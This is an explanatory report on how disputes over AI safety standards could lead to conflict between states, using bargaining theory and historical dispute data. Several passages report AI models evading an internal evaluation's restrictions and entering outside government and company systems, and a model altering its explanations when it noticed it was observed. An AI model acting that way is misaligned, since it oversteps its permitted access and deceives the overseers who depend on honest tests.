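# How disputes among AI companies and governments over safety standards affect the risk of conflict

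## Who disagrees about AI safety standards, and what counts as conflict

Companies that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI), researchers who study it and governments that regulate it disagree about how dangerous it is, what precautions it needs and who should have the power to impose them. They pursue nearly all of these disagreements through essays, lobbying and lawsuits. But some of the parties are states with armed forces, and a state that expected a rival's AI project to lead to domination or disaster might try to stop it. The question is whether and how disputes over safety could lead to such a conflict.

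Disputes over safety standards are more serious because of two ideas, superintelligence and loss of control. *Superintelligence* means AI far more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. *Loss of control* means an outcome in which an AI system acts against its developers' intentions and they cannot stop or correct it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science that more than 100 experts helped to produce, uses the term only when regaining control is impossible or extremely costly. A chatbot that threatens its user does not qualify if its developers can still withdraw it.

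### What a safety standard is

A safety standard is any rule, threshold or test that sets the precautions an AI system needs before anyone trains, uses or releases it. Companies, legislatures and technical bodies issue these standards, which range from voluntary to binding.

In September 2023 Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude, published a Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out how it meant to assess and limit potentially catastrophic risks from its models. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, Anthropic was the first company to publish such a framework, and eleven others have since done so. Anthropic (2026) describes the policy as voluntary, and the company revises it often. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, provides for risk reports and outside reviewers.

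California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. The law firm Goodwin (2025) calls it the first American legislation on the safety of "frontier" AI, meaning the most capable systems of the day. According to the California Legislature's summary, a large developer must write, publish and carry out a safety framework. It must also send the state's emergency office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from the models it uses internally. The developer still chooses much of the framework's content. Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill in 2024.

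Technical guidelines deal with method. One is the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's AI Risk Management Framework (2023), which is voluntary for companies. Such guidelines depend heavily on how well people can test AI systems, and *Converging Risks* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) explains why testing is hard. A high score on virology questions does not show that a model can help someone do harmful biological work. A low score can also mislead, because some dangers appear only when users connect the model to other tools.

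### The parties, and why they differ about the danger

The companies disagree with one another about safety standards. OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic and Google want shared standards and stronger outside evaluation, while Meta and the chipmaker Nvidia prefer to rely on company discretion and competition, according to *'AI 안전' 놓고 갈린 빅테크⋯경쟁사끼리도 손잡았다* (정, 2026), an article on the South Korean site iNews24. Elon Musk, whose company xAI is now part of SpaceX, agrees that development should slow but is wary of a supervisory body that the large companies would lead.

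Governments are also divided. The Trump administration has favoured light regulation, largely because it fears losing ground to China, but some White House officials want tighter supervision for national security reasons. California, other states and the European Union have gone ahead with their own rules. Researchers work at universities, independent evaluators and the AI companies, and those at the companies do not always share their employer's confidence. Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules* relays reports that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI fear their strongest internal models could become too capable to release safely.

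Expert estimates of the danger from AI span nearly the whole possible range. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, cites the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99%, and Yann LeCun, a pioneer of machine learning, who puts it at effectively zero.

People disagree about the danger partly because loss of control requires several things to go wrong together. Bengio and colleagues name three: AI systems must become able to undermine human control, they must have some tendency to use that ability, and people must deploy them where they have the opportunity to do so. Anyone who confidently rejects one of these can dismiss the danger, even if they accept the other two. LeCun and Yampolskiy can therefore be at opposite ends of the scale without disagreeing about everything.

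Bengio and colleagues judged in February 2026 that AI systems did not yet have the necessary abilities. An incident in July has since cast doubt on that judgment. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, OpenAI models evaded the restrictions of an internal evaluation and got into systems belonging to Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and to the Australian and Canadian governments. Nothing in that account suggests that OpenAI could not regain control, but the incident makes it harder to argue that such behaviour occurs only in laboratory exercises.

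People also compare AI to different things. *Converging Risks* describes three camps. The first sees AI as a mirage, like cryptocurrency, where the promises have exceeded what the product delivers. The second sees it as a powerful but normal technology, like electricity, which changed the economy only as factories reorganised around it. People who make this comparison expect to have decades to adapt. The third camp expects AI systems to become powers in their own right, and compares their rise to encounters with unfamiliar forms of intelligence or to biological evolution, which leads people to expect a competitor.

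More evidence would help, but it may not come in time. The Federation of American Scientists notes that some analysts base their projections on test scores, while others give more weight to failures in everyday use and to slow adoption. Others argue that waiting for direct proof of the worst outcomes is a mistake, because the proof might be the catastrophe itself. Bengio and colleagues call this an "evidence dilemma", in which a government may entrench a poor rule by acting early or leave people exposed by waiting. This is perhaps the deepest source of disagreement, since people can read the same test results and still differ about who has to prove what.

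Some experts may disagree about AI risk because they don't know the arguments. Field emailed a survey to 1,090 people with experience in AI, and 111 replied. About three quarters agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence", or knew it only by name. This is the idea that self-preservation and gaining resources would be useful to AI systems with very different goals. The least concerned respondents were the least familiar with such concepts. Safety researchers averaged 1.29 on a five-point scale of agreement that people can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly, while academics averaged 2.93.

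These figures deserve some caution. Nine in ten of the people Field approached did not answer, and the sample included only about ten safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship programme. The direction of causation is also unclear. Not knowing the literature may make people complacent, but people also tend not to read about ideas they find implausible.

### Five kinds of dispute

It matters what a dispute about AI safety is about. The classification below, devised for this report, sorts disputes by what the parties disagree about. A real dispute will often involve more than one kind of disagreement.

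A dispute of *fact* concerns how dangerous a system is. OpenAI's tests of its GPT-6 Astra model, released in September 2026, show how such a dispute can arise. On one internal safety test, the share of misaligned outcomes, in which the model departed from its developers' intentions, fell to 3.4%, from 18.8% for an earlier model. Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI also found Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor, and that the model sometimes altered its explanations when it recognised that it was being observed. Readers of these results could disagree about whether Astra is safer than the earlier model or just better at appearing safe.

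People who agree on the facts may still disagree about how much risk is acceptable, which is a dispute over *threshold*. Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to meet a higher safety standard. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted a wider safety margin, and that no incident prompted the delay. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, by contrast, holds that competition and legal liability already give companies enough reason to be safe, and he opposes a common pace for the whole industry.

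Disputes of *authority* are about who decides. In October 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each sent California proposals for stopping dangerous AI systems, which the Russian technology site iXBT compared in *Anthropic и OpenAI предложили разные способы остановки опасных ИИ* (2026). Both companies favour technical means of shutting a system down, which OpenAI would require developers to build and to use when a threat arises. Anthropic would go further and let the state's attorney general ask a court to suspend a model once an independent check had confirmed a risk of catastrophic harm, so a judge would make the final decision. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over military use of its models is also largely about authority.

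In a dispute of *compliance*, the parties disagree about whether someone is keeping an existing rule. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of several AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside audits, which Trump called "morally binding" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The signatories have since agreed to hire their external auditors by the end of December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Until those auditors report, outsiders have little evidence of compliance beyond what each company says. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution had already warned that auditing would remain "company-controlled" until the companies made firm and public commitments (Huamani and Chan, 2026, *AI rivals found rare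 agreement on safety*).

Finally, a dispute of *advantage* is about who gains from a rule. David Sacks, who co-chairs Trump's council of science advisers, has warned that large AI companies may use safety as a pretext for rules that suit them. The suspicion has some basis. Cheaper "open-weight" models, which anyone can download and run, are catching up with the closed models that OpenAI and Anthropic sell, and costly safety rules could slow their developers down. But Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, a critic of the large companies, told Tom's Hardware that many of their safety concerns are "very genuinely held". The same suspicion is harsher between states. ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) reports that Beijing accused Amodei of fearmongering when he called for a slowdown that would keep American chip restrictions on China in place.

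Better testing can narrow disputes about facts, and inspections can settle disputes about compliance, but neither changes who profits from a rule. A party that suspects its rival of seeking an advantage also has reason to discount what that rival reports about the facts, even if the report is honest.

### Four levels of escalation

Escalation is a move from a milder to a harsher means of pursuing a dispute. Four levels are enough for present purposes:

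1. Public criticism, such as hostile essays, open letters and diplomatic rebukes.
2. Legal and economic pressure, such as lawsuits, fines, sanctions, export controls and refusals to supply a customer.
3. Covert sabotage and cyberattack, such as secretly corrupting the data on which a rival trains a model, or disabling its computers with malicious software.
4. Armed force, such as a missile strike on a data centre.

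In this report, "serious conflict" means only levels three and four. The definition needs to be firm because journalists and politicians call lobbying and trade restrictions over AI "battles" and "wars". An American ban on selling advanced chips to China may do more economic damage than a small act of sabotage, but it is public, and the injured side can retaliate in kind or negotiate. None of the example disputes above has gone beyond legal and economic pressure.

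Espionage is a borderline case. Stealing a copy of a valuable model does not by itself count as serious conflict, because it destroys nothing and leaves the victim's systems running. The victim may still be alarmed, since a spy who can get in to copy a model can perhaps also damage it.

The levels rank actions by harshness, and a dispute need not move through them in order. A government planning to sabotage a foreign laboratory would have good reason to avoid a public quarrel first, since complaints would alert the target. The parties also differ in what they can do. A company can sue a competitor, lobby against it or even hack it, but it has no military, so a disagreement between companies could end in armed force only if a state took it up first.

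### Fights and accidents

A safety dispute can do harm in two ways that people often confuse. It can cause a fight, for example if one state attacks another's AI project because it thinks the project is reckless. It can also weaken precautions and so cause an accident, without hostility from anyone. *Converging Risks* describes this second danger when it warns that commercial pressure and geopolitical competition reduce the incentive to slow down or to invest in shared safety. GovAI similarly worried that other companies would treat Anthropic's February 2026 revision of its policy as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

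Reducing the risk of conflict can raise the risk of accidents, and vice versa. Rivals might settle a dispute by agreeing on a weak standard, which would make an accident more likely. A state that used threats to impose a strict standard on others might make an accident less likely but raise the risk of conflict. A policy that reduces one risk should therefore be checked for its effect on the other.

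A single event can also involve both. In July 2026, OpenAI's models accidentally got into government systems in Australia and Canada, both US allies. A rival government that found an American model in its networks would have to decide, perhaps within hours, whether to believe that the intrusion was an accident.

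## Why most disputes are settled without force, and when bargaining fails

A government that found a foreign AI model in its networks would have a strong reason not to respond with force, because fighting causes heavy losses. If two states fight and then settle, both would have been better off agreeing to the same settlement beforehand, even if one of them expected to win. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) described the central puzzle about war as why states fight despite this. He argued that an explanation must show what kept the two sides from a deal both would have preferred, as well as that each hoped to gain from fighting.

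### The bargaining range

In Fearon's model, two states, A and B, disagree about how to divide a prize worth 1 to each of them, such as territory or influence over the rules for AI. If they fight, A wins the whole prize with probability p, and B wins it with probability 1 − p. The war also inflicts losses of a on A and b on B, in the same units as the prize. A can therefore expect p − a from fighting, and B can expect 1 − p − b.

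The alternative is a peaceful split, in which A gets a share x and B gets 1 − x. A prefers this to war if x is more than p − a. B prefers it if 1 − x is more than 1 − p − b, which means x is less than p + b. So both sides prefer any split that gives A between p − a and p + b to war. These splits make up the *bargaining range*, whose width is a + b, the combined cost of the war.

Suppose the prize is worth 1, A's chance of winning a war, p, is 0.6, and each side would lose 0.1 by fighting. A then expects 0.5 from war and B expects 0.3, which adds up to only 0.8 because the war destroys the rest. The bargaining range for A's share therefore runs from 0.5 to 0.7, and both sides would prefer any split within it to fighting.

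The range can vanish if the two sides disagree about who would win. Suppose A believes its chance of winning is 0.8, while B believes A's chance is only 0.5. A demands at least 0.7 (0.8 minus its cost of 0.1), and B concedes at most 0.6 (0.5 plus its cost of 0.1), so no split satisfies both. In general, optimism prevents a deal when the gap between the two estimates, here 0.3, is larger than the combined cost of fighting, here 0.2.

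In the model, the losses from fighting matter relative to the value of what is in dispute. A government that thought its independence was at stake might accept a war that would be absurd over a testing rule. This partly explains why most safety disputes stay at the level of lobbying and lawsuits, since either party could gain very little by force compared with what it would lose. A dispute can also become more dangerous without any change in weapons if one side comes to believe that much more depends on it.

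The result rests on three assumptions. There must be a true probability of victory, even if neither side knows it. The states must not prefer gambling, so that they would take a sure half of the prize at least as readily as a coin toss for all of it. And they must be able to divide the prize finely enough for a split to fall inside the range. Fearon thought these assumptions were fairly modest, and looked for the causes of war mainly in the information states hide and the promises they cannot credibly make.

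### Hidden strength and hidden test results

*Private information* is what one side knows about its own strength, resolve or safety that the other cannot check. Private information alone does not explain a war, because the two sides could tell each other what they know. Fearon argues that they also have a motive to mislead, since a state that seems stronger or more willing to fight gets a better deal.

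Suppose, with p still at 0.6, that A does not know B's cost of war, which has a 60% chance of being 0.3 and a 40% chance of being 0.1. If A demands 0.7, B accepts either way. If A demands 0.9, B accepts only if its cost is high, and otherwise there is a war, which is worth 0.5 to A. Demanding 0.9 therefore brings A an average of 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74. That is more than 0.7, so A demands 0.9 and runs a 40% risk of war. B cannot prevent this by announcing that its cost is low, because it would make the same announcement if its cost were high.

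In July 1914 the Russian foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. German leaders expected Russia to bluster, so they gave the warning little weight. In 1904 Russia and Japan disagreed about their relative strength. Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty if Japan attacked at once. The Japanese had much better intelligence about both armies, but they could not use it to win concessions, because the Russians would not have believed them and revealing how Japan meant to win would have spoiled the plan.

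AI may make such problems worse. Satellites can count missile silos and measure data centres, but they cannot show which algorithms run inside a data centre or how capable the resulting model is. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) that rivals are therefore likely to disagree about the balance of power, and that both could go to war expecting to win. One side might also enter a crisis without knowing that the other had broken into its systems. Like Japan, the side that had broken in could not demonstrate its advantage without risking its loss, since the other side could then repair the flaw.

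Governments have motives both to understate and to exaggerate what safety tests show. A government that wanted to avoid outside limits on its AI project would play down a failed test. If it wanted to deter an attack, it might exaggerate what its models could do, and if it wanted a rival to slow down, it might exaggerate the danger of the rival's models. Other governments know this, so they have reason to discount both reassuring and alarming reports.

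Parties can disagree about their prospects even when neither is hiding information. When OpenAI found the reasoning of its Astra model harder to monitor, it became less sure what its own tests meant. Fearon's strict theory does not cover this case, because fully rational parties with the same evidence should reach the same estimate. But he acknowledged that honest disagreement about a complicated world might matter more than military secrets. If secrets were the main problem, leaders should lower their estimate of their chances of winning when an opponent refuses to back down, and he knew of no clear case in which they had. Nobody has fought a war with advanced AI, so the parties have even less shared experience to bring their estimates together.

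Learning the truth about a rival can also lead to war. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, uses the example of Britain in the 1930s. British leaders were at first unsure how much Hitler wanted, and made a series of concessions, hoping each would be enough. After Germany occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia, they became more confident about his aims and decided they would rather fight than satisfy him. An inspection that revealed a rival on the verge of a dangerous breakthrough might have the same effect.

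### Promises that a stronger rival could break

A *commitment problem* arises when a deal fails because one side will later have both the power and the motive to break it. It can cause war even between states that know everything about each other.

Suppose A and B agree to pause work on their strongest AI systems until safety research catches up. A will be much stronger when the pause ends, perhaps because it has kept building data centres. In a simplified version of Fearon's model, there are two stages, the pause and the period after it, and the two sides divide a prize worth 1 in each. A's chance of winning a war is 0.3 during the pause and 0.9 afterwards. War lowers each side's payoff by 0.1, and the winner takes the whole prize in that stage and any later one.

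If B attacks during the pause, it can expect 0.7 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.3. If B waits, A can give it at most the whole prize during the pause, which is worth 1. Afterwards A can demand everything, because B's one-in-ten chance of winning would only just offset its losses from fighting. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1 to B, so B attacks.

Both sides would gain from a deal that gave B 0.7 of the prize in each stage. B would get 1.4 in total and A would get 0.6, which is more than the 0.5 A can expect from a war during the pause. But A would have no reason to keep accepting 0.3 per stage once it was strong enough to expect 0.8 from fighting.

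The outcome depends on how much A's chance rises. If it rose only to 0.5, B could count on 0.4 after the pause, and a large enough concession during the pause would bring B's total to 1.4, more than B would get by attacking. Powell finds that large, rapid shifts in power underlie several kinds of commitment problem that scholars had treated separately. For AI, this means the speed of progress matters at least as much as how capable the systems eventually become.

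Fearon stresses that a declining state like B fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival has grown stronger, even if it does not expect an attack. German leaders ran such risks in 1914 partly because Russian military power was growing. Russia might have liked to promise restraint in the Balkans, but Austria could not have held a stronger Russia to that promise, so there was little point in offering it.

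A concession can itself cause the shift in power. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, partly because Finnish leaders thought Stalin would use the advantage to demand more, and the two countries went to war. Similarly, a state that gives up computing power or months of training time for the sake of safety loses some of its ability to resist the next demand.

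A large advantage for whoever strikes first creates a related problem. In the original example, where p is 0.6, suppose a surprise attack by A would raise A's chance to 0.75, while one by B would lower it to 0.45. A will then keep the peace only for 0.65 or more, and B will concede at most 0.55, so no deal satisfies both. Fearon doubted that such advantages often cause wars by themselves, but they leave less room for a deal when something else goes wrong. This could matter for cyberattacks, which often work only if the target does not expect them.

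Some experimental evidence supports treating commitment problems as the more important cause of fighting. *Rationalist Experiments on War* (2015) reports laboratory games designed to separate the effects of commitment problems from those of private information. The commitment problem sharply increased how often players fought, while private information made no significant difference when power was shifting. Laboratory players do not face the losses of war, so the result is better evidence about how these incentives work than about how often states would fight.

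### Risks that nobody can divide

Some disputes seem impossible to compromise on. The Franco-Prussian War grew out of a quarrel over which prince should take the Spanish throne, and only one prince could have it. Fearon accepted that an *indivisible* issue could in principle cause a war, but found this the least convincing of his explanations, because states can pay each other or trade a concession on one issue for a concession on another. They can even draw lots, as Mafia families apparently have done to share out construction contracts.

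Powell argues that indivisibility is really a commitment problem. Two states could settle a disputed throne with a lottery that gives each the same odds of winning as a war would, and both would avoid the losses of fighting. But they have no way to make the loser accept the result.

A risk of disaster from AI appears at first to be an indivisible issue, because if A's system escapes human control, B cannot arrange to suffer only 30% of the consequences. Fearon's model has no term for such a danger, but one is easy to add. The original bargaining range was 0.5 to 0.7. If B believes that A's AI project carries a risk of disaster equivalent to a loss of 0.3 for B, and that a war would end the project, B will concede at most 0.4. A still demands at least 0.5, so no settlement is acceptable to both.

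But the two states can still bargain over precautions, which, unlike the disaster, come in degrees. Say A could test its systems more thoroughly at a loss of 0.05 to itself, and that this would cut B's expected loss from 0.3 to 0.05. A would then need at least 0.55 and B would concede up to 0.65, so a deal is possible again. A can accept it without sharing B's fears, as long as A would lose less from the precautions than from a fight. The deal fails if nothing short of ending the project would reassure B, or if B cannot tell whether A has taken the precautions.

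Disputes are easier to settle when both sides believe there is a danger of losing control of AI. Rendall and colleagues argue that a race to superintelligence could end in a loss of control that would harm all of humanity, which makes winning the race worth less to everyone. If only one side believes this, a settlement is harder to reach, because the worried state has a reason to fight that the other considers imaginary and may mistake for a pretext.

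### Could AI shift power that far?

Commitment problems are most severe when power shifts suddenly and by a large amount, and some people expect advanced AI to cause such a shift. They worry that one state could gain a *decisive advantage*, a lead in AI large enough to overpower or coerce all others. States keep treaties partly because a state that breaks them loses trade, allies and trust. A state with a decisive advantage would have little to fear from these penalties. Its rivals might be happy to let it build superintelligence if it could guarantee to share the benefits and leave them alone, since that would be far better than a nuclear war. They have a reason to fight because no such guarantee exists.

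Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, consider how the United States might make such a promise believable, and find two difficulties. A penalty that seems heavy today may seem trivial once AI has made the country immensely richer and stronger. And its leaders may be replaced, or may change their minds once they are close to being able to dominate other countries.

Both difficulties are worst when rivals are certain of what is coming, which in practice they would not be. A rival might doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States is about to get one, or that it would use one to destroy other countries. Patell and Guest argue that partial reassurance could then be enough. The pause example supports this. If B saw only a 40% chance that A's strength would jump to 0.9, and a 60% chance that it would stay at 0.3, waiting could be worth as much as 1.36 to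 B, more than the 1.3 it expects from attacking. Although uncertainty makes bargaining over relative strength harder, it can help to keep the peace here.

In his chapter in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Fearon himself doubts that AI could shift power that much between states with nuclear weapons. A nuclear state can destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. This is why North Korea is quite secure against invasion, despite having a tiny economy and less than half of South Korea's population. AI could change this only by making possible a first strike that disarmed the other side or a nearly perfect defence.

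Fearon thinks neither a disarming strike nor a perfect missile shield is likely. A disarming strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers and hidden warheads all at once, in an operation with thousands of steps that nobody could rehearse. The target could make this harder by using decoys and disconnecting its weapons from outside networks. Even against a perfect missile shield, a desperate state could smuggle bombs into its enemy's cities, much as criminals smuggle drugs.

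Nuclear retaliation would make war very damaging for both sides, however far ahead one of them was in AI. Fearon compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction, in which the side willing to run more risk can prevail over a stronger opponent. If he is right, the commitment problem is much milder than talk of decisive advantage suggests. Private information remains a problem, because the outcome of such an auction depends heavily on resolve, which is easy to fake.

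Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* supports these doubts by arguing that enemies in ordinary warfare adapt, which limits what even a perfect intelligence could achieve on the battlefield. It concludes that there would be little reason for secrecy or a headlong race, but only to the extent that policymakers accept this argument.

That condition may not hold. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, argues that stability depends on what leaders believe about AI, true or not. A government that wrongly expected to lose its nuclear deterrent would have the same motive to attack as one that was right. Rendall and colleagues add that even an unjustified fear of a first strike could make states quick to attack in a crisis. They also object to Fearon's reluctance to reason about superintelligence at all, because a threat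 that is hard to imagine is not necessarily improbable.

Fearon's argument is most persuasive about invasion and conquest, where the obstacles are physical and the defender has many easy ways to respond. It is weaker for computer networks, as the accidental intrusion by OpenAI's models showed, though nothing suggests that the systems they entered were isolated in the way he recommends for nuclear weapons. He also concedes that he has no answer to an AI that could control people's minds, which he regards as fanciful. Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, also consider a preventive war over AI unlikely in absolute terms.

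### Leaders, publics and companies

Fearon meant his model to show why even sensible governments might fight, and he did not deny that foolish ones do. Some leaders overrate their armies out of national pride, or because their advisers tell them what they want to hear. In the model, such a leader behaves like one who has misestimated p, but new information may not correct the mistake. Rendall and colleagues worry that time pressure and large amounts of AI-generated data could make errors more likely in a crisis. They also point out that misjudgement can make an attack less likely. A leader who dismisses superintelligence as science fiction sees no reason to attack anyone over it, although the same complacency makes an accident more likely.

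The model also treats each state as a single actor that suffers the losses from its own wars. In reality, soldiers and citizens suffer most of them, and a leader may even benefit. Suppose war would bring A's leader a personal gain of 0.15 instead of a cost of 0.1. With p at 0.6, the leader will accept no less than 0.75 and B will still concede no more than 0.7, so there is no deal. Domestic politics can also make it impossible to win support for a reasonable compromise, or easy to break a promise. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, particularly if the United States seemed to gain from it.

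Unlike states, companies have courts above them. When two companies sign a contract, a judge can enforce it even if one later becomes far stronger, which removes much of the commitment problem. Private information can still prevent a settlement. Fearon notes that economists explain costly lawsuits the same way he explains wars, since each party knows things about its own case that the other does not. But when bargaining between companies fails, the usual result is a trial rather than the use of force.

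Courts are less help with voluntary safety policies, which companies can usually rewrite as they please. A company that slows down because it trusts a competitor to do the same will probably have no legal remedy if the competitor speeds up.

Foreign governments may not distinguish so clearly between companies and states. Patell and Guest cite research on how Chinese military researchers reacted to AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind that played the board game Go better than any human. The military researchers consistently treated the company's abilities as an extension of American power. A government that thinks this way may see an American company's decision to drop a safeguard as a decision by the United States, and no court has authority over both countries.

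## What earlier disputes over rules and dangerous technology led to

If fighting is as wasteful as the bargaining model implies, disagreements about rules should seldom end in force. Past disputes offer a rough test of this prediction. Political scientists have catalogued armed disputes since 1816 by what the states wanted, and governments have argued for decades about the safety of one another's food, machinery and power stations.

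### Which issues states fight over

The usual source is the Militarized Interstate Disputes dataset, which lists cases in which one state threatened, displayed or used force against another. It also records what the dissatisfied state wanted to change. *Territorial* disputes are over land, *regime* disputes over who governs the other country, and *policy* disputes over how the other state behaves. An armed dispute about another country's AI projects would most naturally count as a policy dispute.

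*Foreign Policy Revisionism in the Post-WWII Era* (Gold, 2018) counts the disputes of each type between 1816 and 2001, leaving out those that concerned several issues.

| Issue | Disputes | Disputes with deaths | Share with deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Territory | 1,278 | 636 | 50% |
| Regime | 410 | 148 | 36% |
| Policy | 1,759 | 334 | 19% |

Policy disputes are the most common type and the least deadly. In *Territorial Disputes and the Probability of War, 1816-1992*, Vasquez and Henehan (2001) compared territorial, policy and regime disputes in three samples, with separate analyses for the periods before and after 1945 and for major and minor powers. Territorial disputes had the highest probability of war, while policy disputes led to war less often than chance would predict. Regime disputes were unusually likely to lead to war only after 1945 or when just two minor powers were involved.

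Senese (2005), in *Territory, Contiguity, and International Conflict*, examined every pair of states in every year from 1919 to 1995 and found that shared borders and territorial disagreements jointly affect conflict. This bears on whether territory matters only because neighbours, who have more land to quarrel about, fight more. The evidence for a joint effect was strong for the outbreak of disputes but only partial for the outbreak of wars.

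The share of fatal conflicts that involve territory depends on the counting method. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* cites a review by Paul Hensel and Hein Goemans in which 85% of fatal conflicts between states since 1945 involved territory. In Gold's counts, the share is about half for 1946 to 2001, probably because they exclude disputes with mixed motives. Policy disputes also became deadlier in Gold's counts. From 1990 to 2001, 28% of them caused deaths, and fatal disputes over policy (142) outnumbered those over territory (126).

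"Policy" is a very broad category, however. Gold's list for 1993 to 2001 includes support for foreign militias, weapons inspections, fishing rights and trade embargoes. The American-led invasion of Iraq in 2003, whose stated aims included eliminating weapons of mass destruction, was also largely about policy. The low average is therefore weak evidence about a policy dispute in which one side fears for its survival.

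Gold also found that unequal power made policy disputes more likely after 1945, but not territorial disputes. Strong states seem to challenge the policies of weaker ones when they can. The pattern did not hold for disputes over trade, fishing or refugees.

A policy dispute may also be more dangerous between states that already have other reasons to fight. Senese and Vasquez find in *The Steps to War* that war becomes more likely as territorial disputes, alliances, rivalry and arms races accumulate. The United States and China have a long rivalry, opposing alliances and a continuing confrontation over Taiwan, so a quarrel between them over AI would carry more risk than the same quarrel between Canada and Norway.

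### Disagreements that stayed peaceful

All of these figures come from a dataset that includes a dispute only once someone has threatened or used force, so they cannot show how often ordinary disagreements become armed ones.

*The Issue Correlates of War Territorial Claims Data, 1816-2001*, by Frederick, Hensel and Macaulay, lists every case in which a government officially claimed land that another state held, whether or not anyone threatened force. Of 843 such claims, 42% led to at least one militarised dispute and 27.5% to at least one with deaths. The researchers also scored each claim from 0 to 12 for how much the land mattered, based on factors such as natural resources, strategic position and ethnic ties. More than half of the claims that scored 8 or above led to a militarised dispute, compared with 18% of those that scored 4 or less.

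*Bones of Contention*, by Hensel, Mitchell and colleagues, compared territorial claims with claims over rivers, fishing grounds and other maritime zones, mainly in Europe and the Americas. Governments tried to settle these claims 1,687 times by peaceful means, such as negotiation or arbitration, and 318 times by threat or force. Attempts by threat or force averaged about 1.1 per territorial claim, 0.7 per maritime claim and 0.2 per river claim, although the territorial records go back to 1816 and the others only to 1900.

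The yearly chance of a militarised dispute also rose with the importance of the claim, from around 1% for the least important claims to about five times that for the most important. Recent clashes and failed negotiations made force more likely, and once these were taken into account, the type of issue made little difference. A dispute over a minor issue can therefore become dangerous after enough clashes and failed negotiations.

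The "Cod Wars" were a dispute between Britain and Iceland over a rule on how far from Iceland's coast foreign boats could fish. Although both countries belonged to NATO, Icelandic patrol boats cut British nets, and British warships came to protect the trawlers. Hensel and colleagues judge that the dispute almost produced a war in the 1970s. Fish were vital to Iceland's economy, and Iceland could enforce its rule only by confronting foreign boats at sea.

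No comparable list of disagreements over safety rules seems to exist, so nobody can calculate what share turned violent. Hensel and colleagues place disputes over shrimp imports and aircraft subsidies in their lowest category of importance, because they matter a lot to particular companies but very little to most people. Governments have a routine procedure for handling such disputes, and its records give some idea of how many there are.

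### Complaints about product rules

The World Trade Organization (WTO) lets its members regulate products for safety, but their rules should not restrict trade more than safety requires. A government that thinks another's rule goes too far can raise a "specific trade concern" in the Committee on Technical Barriers to Trade. Officials from the other country then explain the rule, and they may amend it, delay it or leave it unchanged. If they leave it unchanged, the complaining government can raise the concern again at the next meeting.

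According to the WTO, the committee discussed 201 concerns in one recent review period. Eleven were "persistent", meaning members had discussed them at least 16 times. The WTO's *Members spotlight transparency and development in discussions on standards and regulations* (2025) reports that members raised 78 concerns, 20 of them new, during one week of meetings that June. A separate committee handles food safety and the health of animals and plants. It had 71 concerns before it in November 2025 and 79 in June 2026, according to Food Safety News' *Trade concerns rise again at WTO meeting* (2026).

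Few of these complaints become formal cases. WTO members filed 13 new formal disputes of all kinds in 2025, up from 10 the year before (MLex, *WTO complaints rose in 2025 as members pursue reform, annual report says*, 2026). Even if all 13 had begun as concerns in the technical barriers committee, they would equal about 6% of the 201 concerns discussed there. The true share must be lower, since formal cases also cover tariffs, subsidies and dumping.

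Successful diplomacy explains only part of this restraint. The WTO's Appellate Body has had no members since 2020 because governments could not agree on replacements, so a country that loses a case can block the ruling by filing an appeal that no one can hear. Some governments may have stopped bringing cases because they no longer expect a result. Even so, they have responded with tariffs and more meetings, and a dispute over a labelling rule is too minor for them to consider anything harsher.

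### Twenty years over hormone-treated beef

A food safety dispute between the United States and the European Community, the forerunner of the EU, escalated when neither side gave way. Many American ranchers use growth hormones in cattle. The Community banned the practice and, from 1989, imports of meat from treated animals. European officials cited possible health risks, including cancer. The American government considered the meat safe and the ban a way of protecting European farmers. The two sides therefore disagreed about the facts, how much risk to accept and who gained from the rule.

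The United States immediately imposed 100% duties on about $100 million of European goods a year. It withdrew them in 1996, when it took the case to the new WTO. In 1998 the Appellate Body found that the ban was not based on a proper risk assessment. The EU kept the ban anyway, and in July 1999 the WTO authorised American retaliation worth $116.8 million a year, an amount meant to match the lost trade. The United States chose well-known products with vocal producers, including Roquefort cheese and Dijon mustard. A few weeks later French farmers dismantled a half-built McDonald's in the town of Millau.

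In 2009 the two sides reached a settlement that did not resolve the original question. The EU kept its ban but agreed to admit a duty-free quota of beef from untreated cattle, and the United States reduced its sanctions and ended them in 2011. A further agreement in 2019 reserved most of the quota for American producers.

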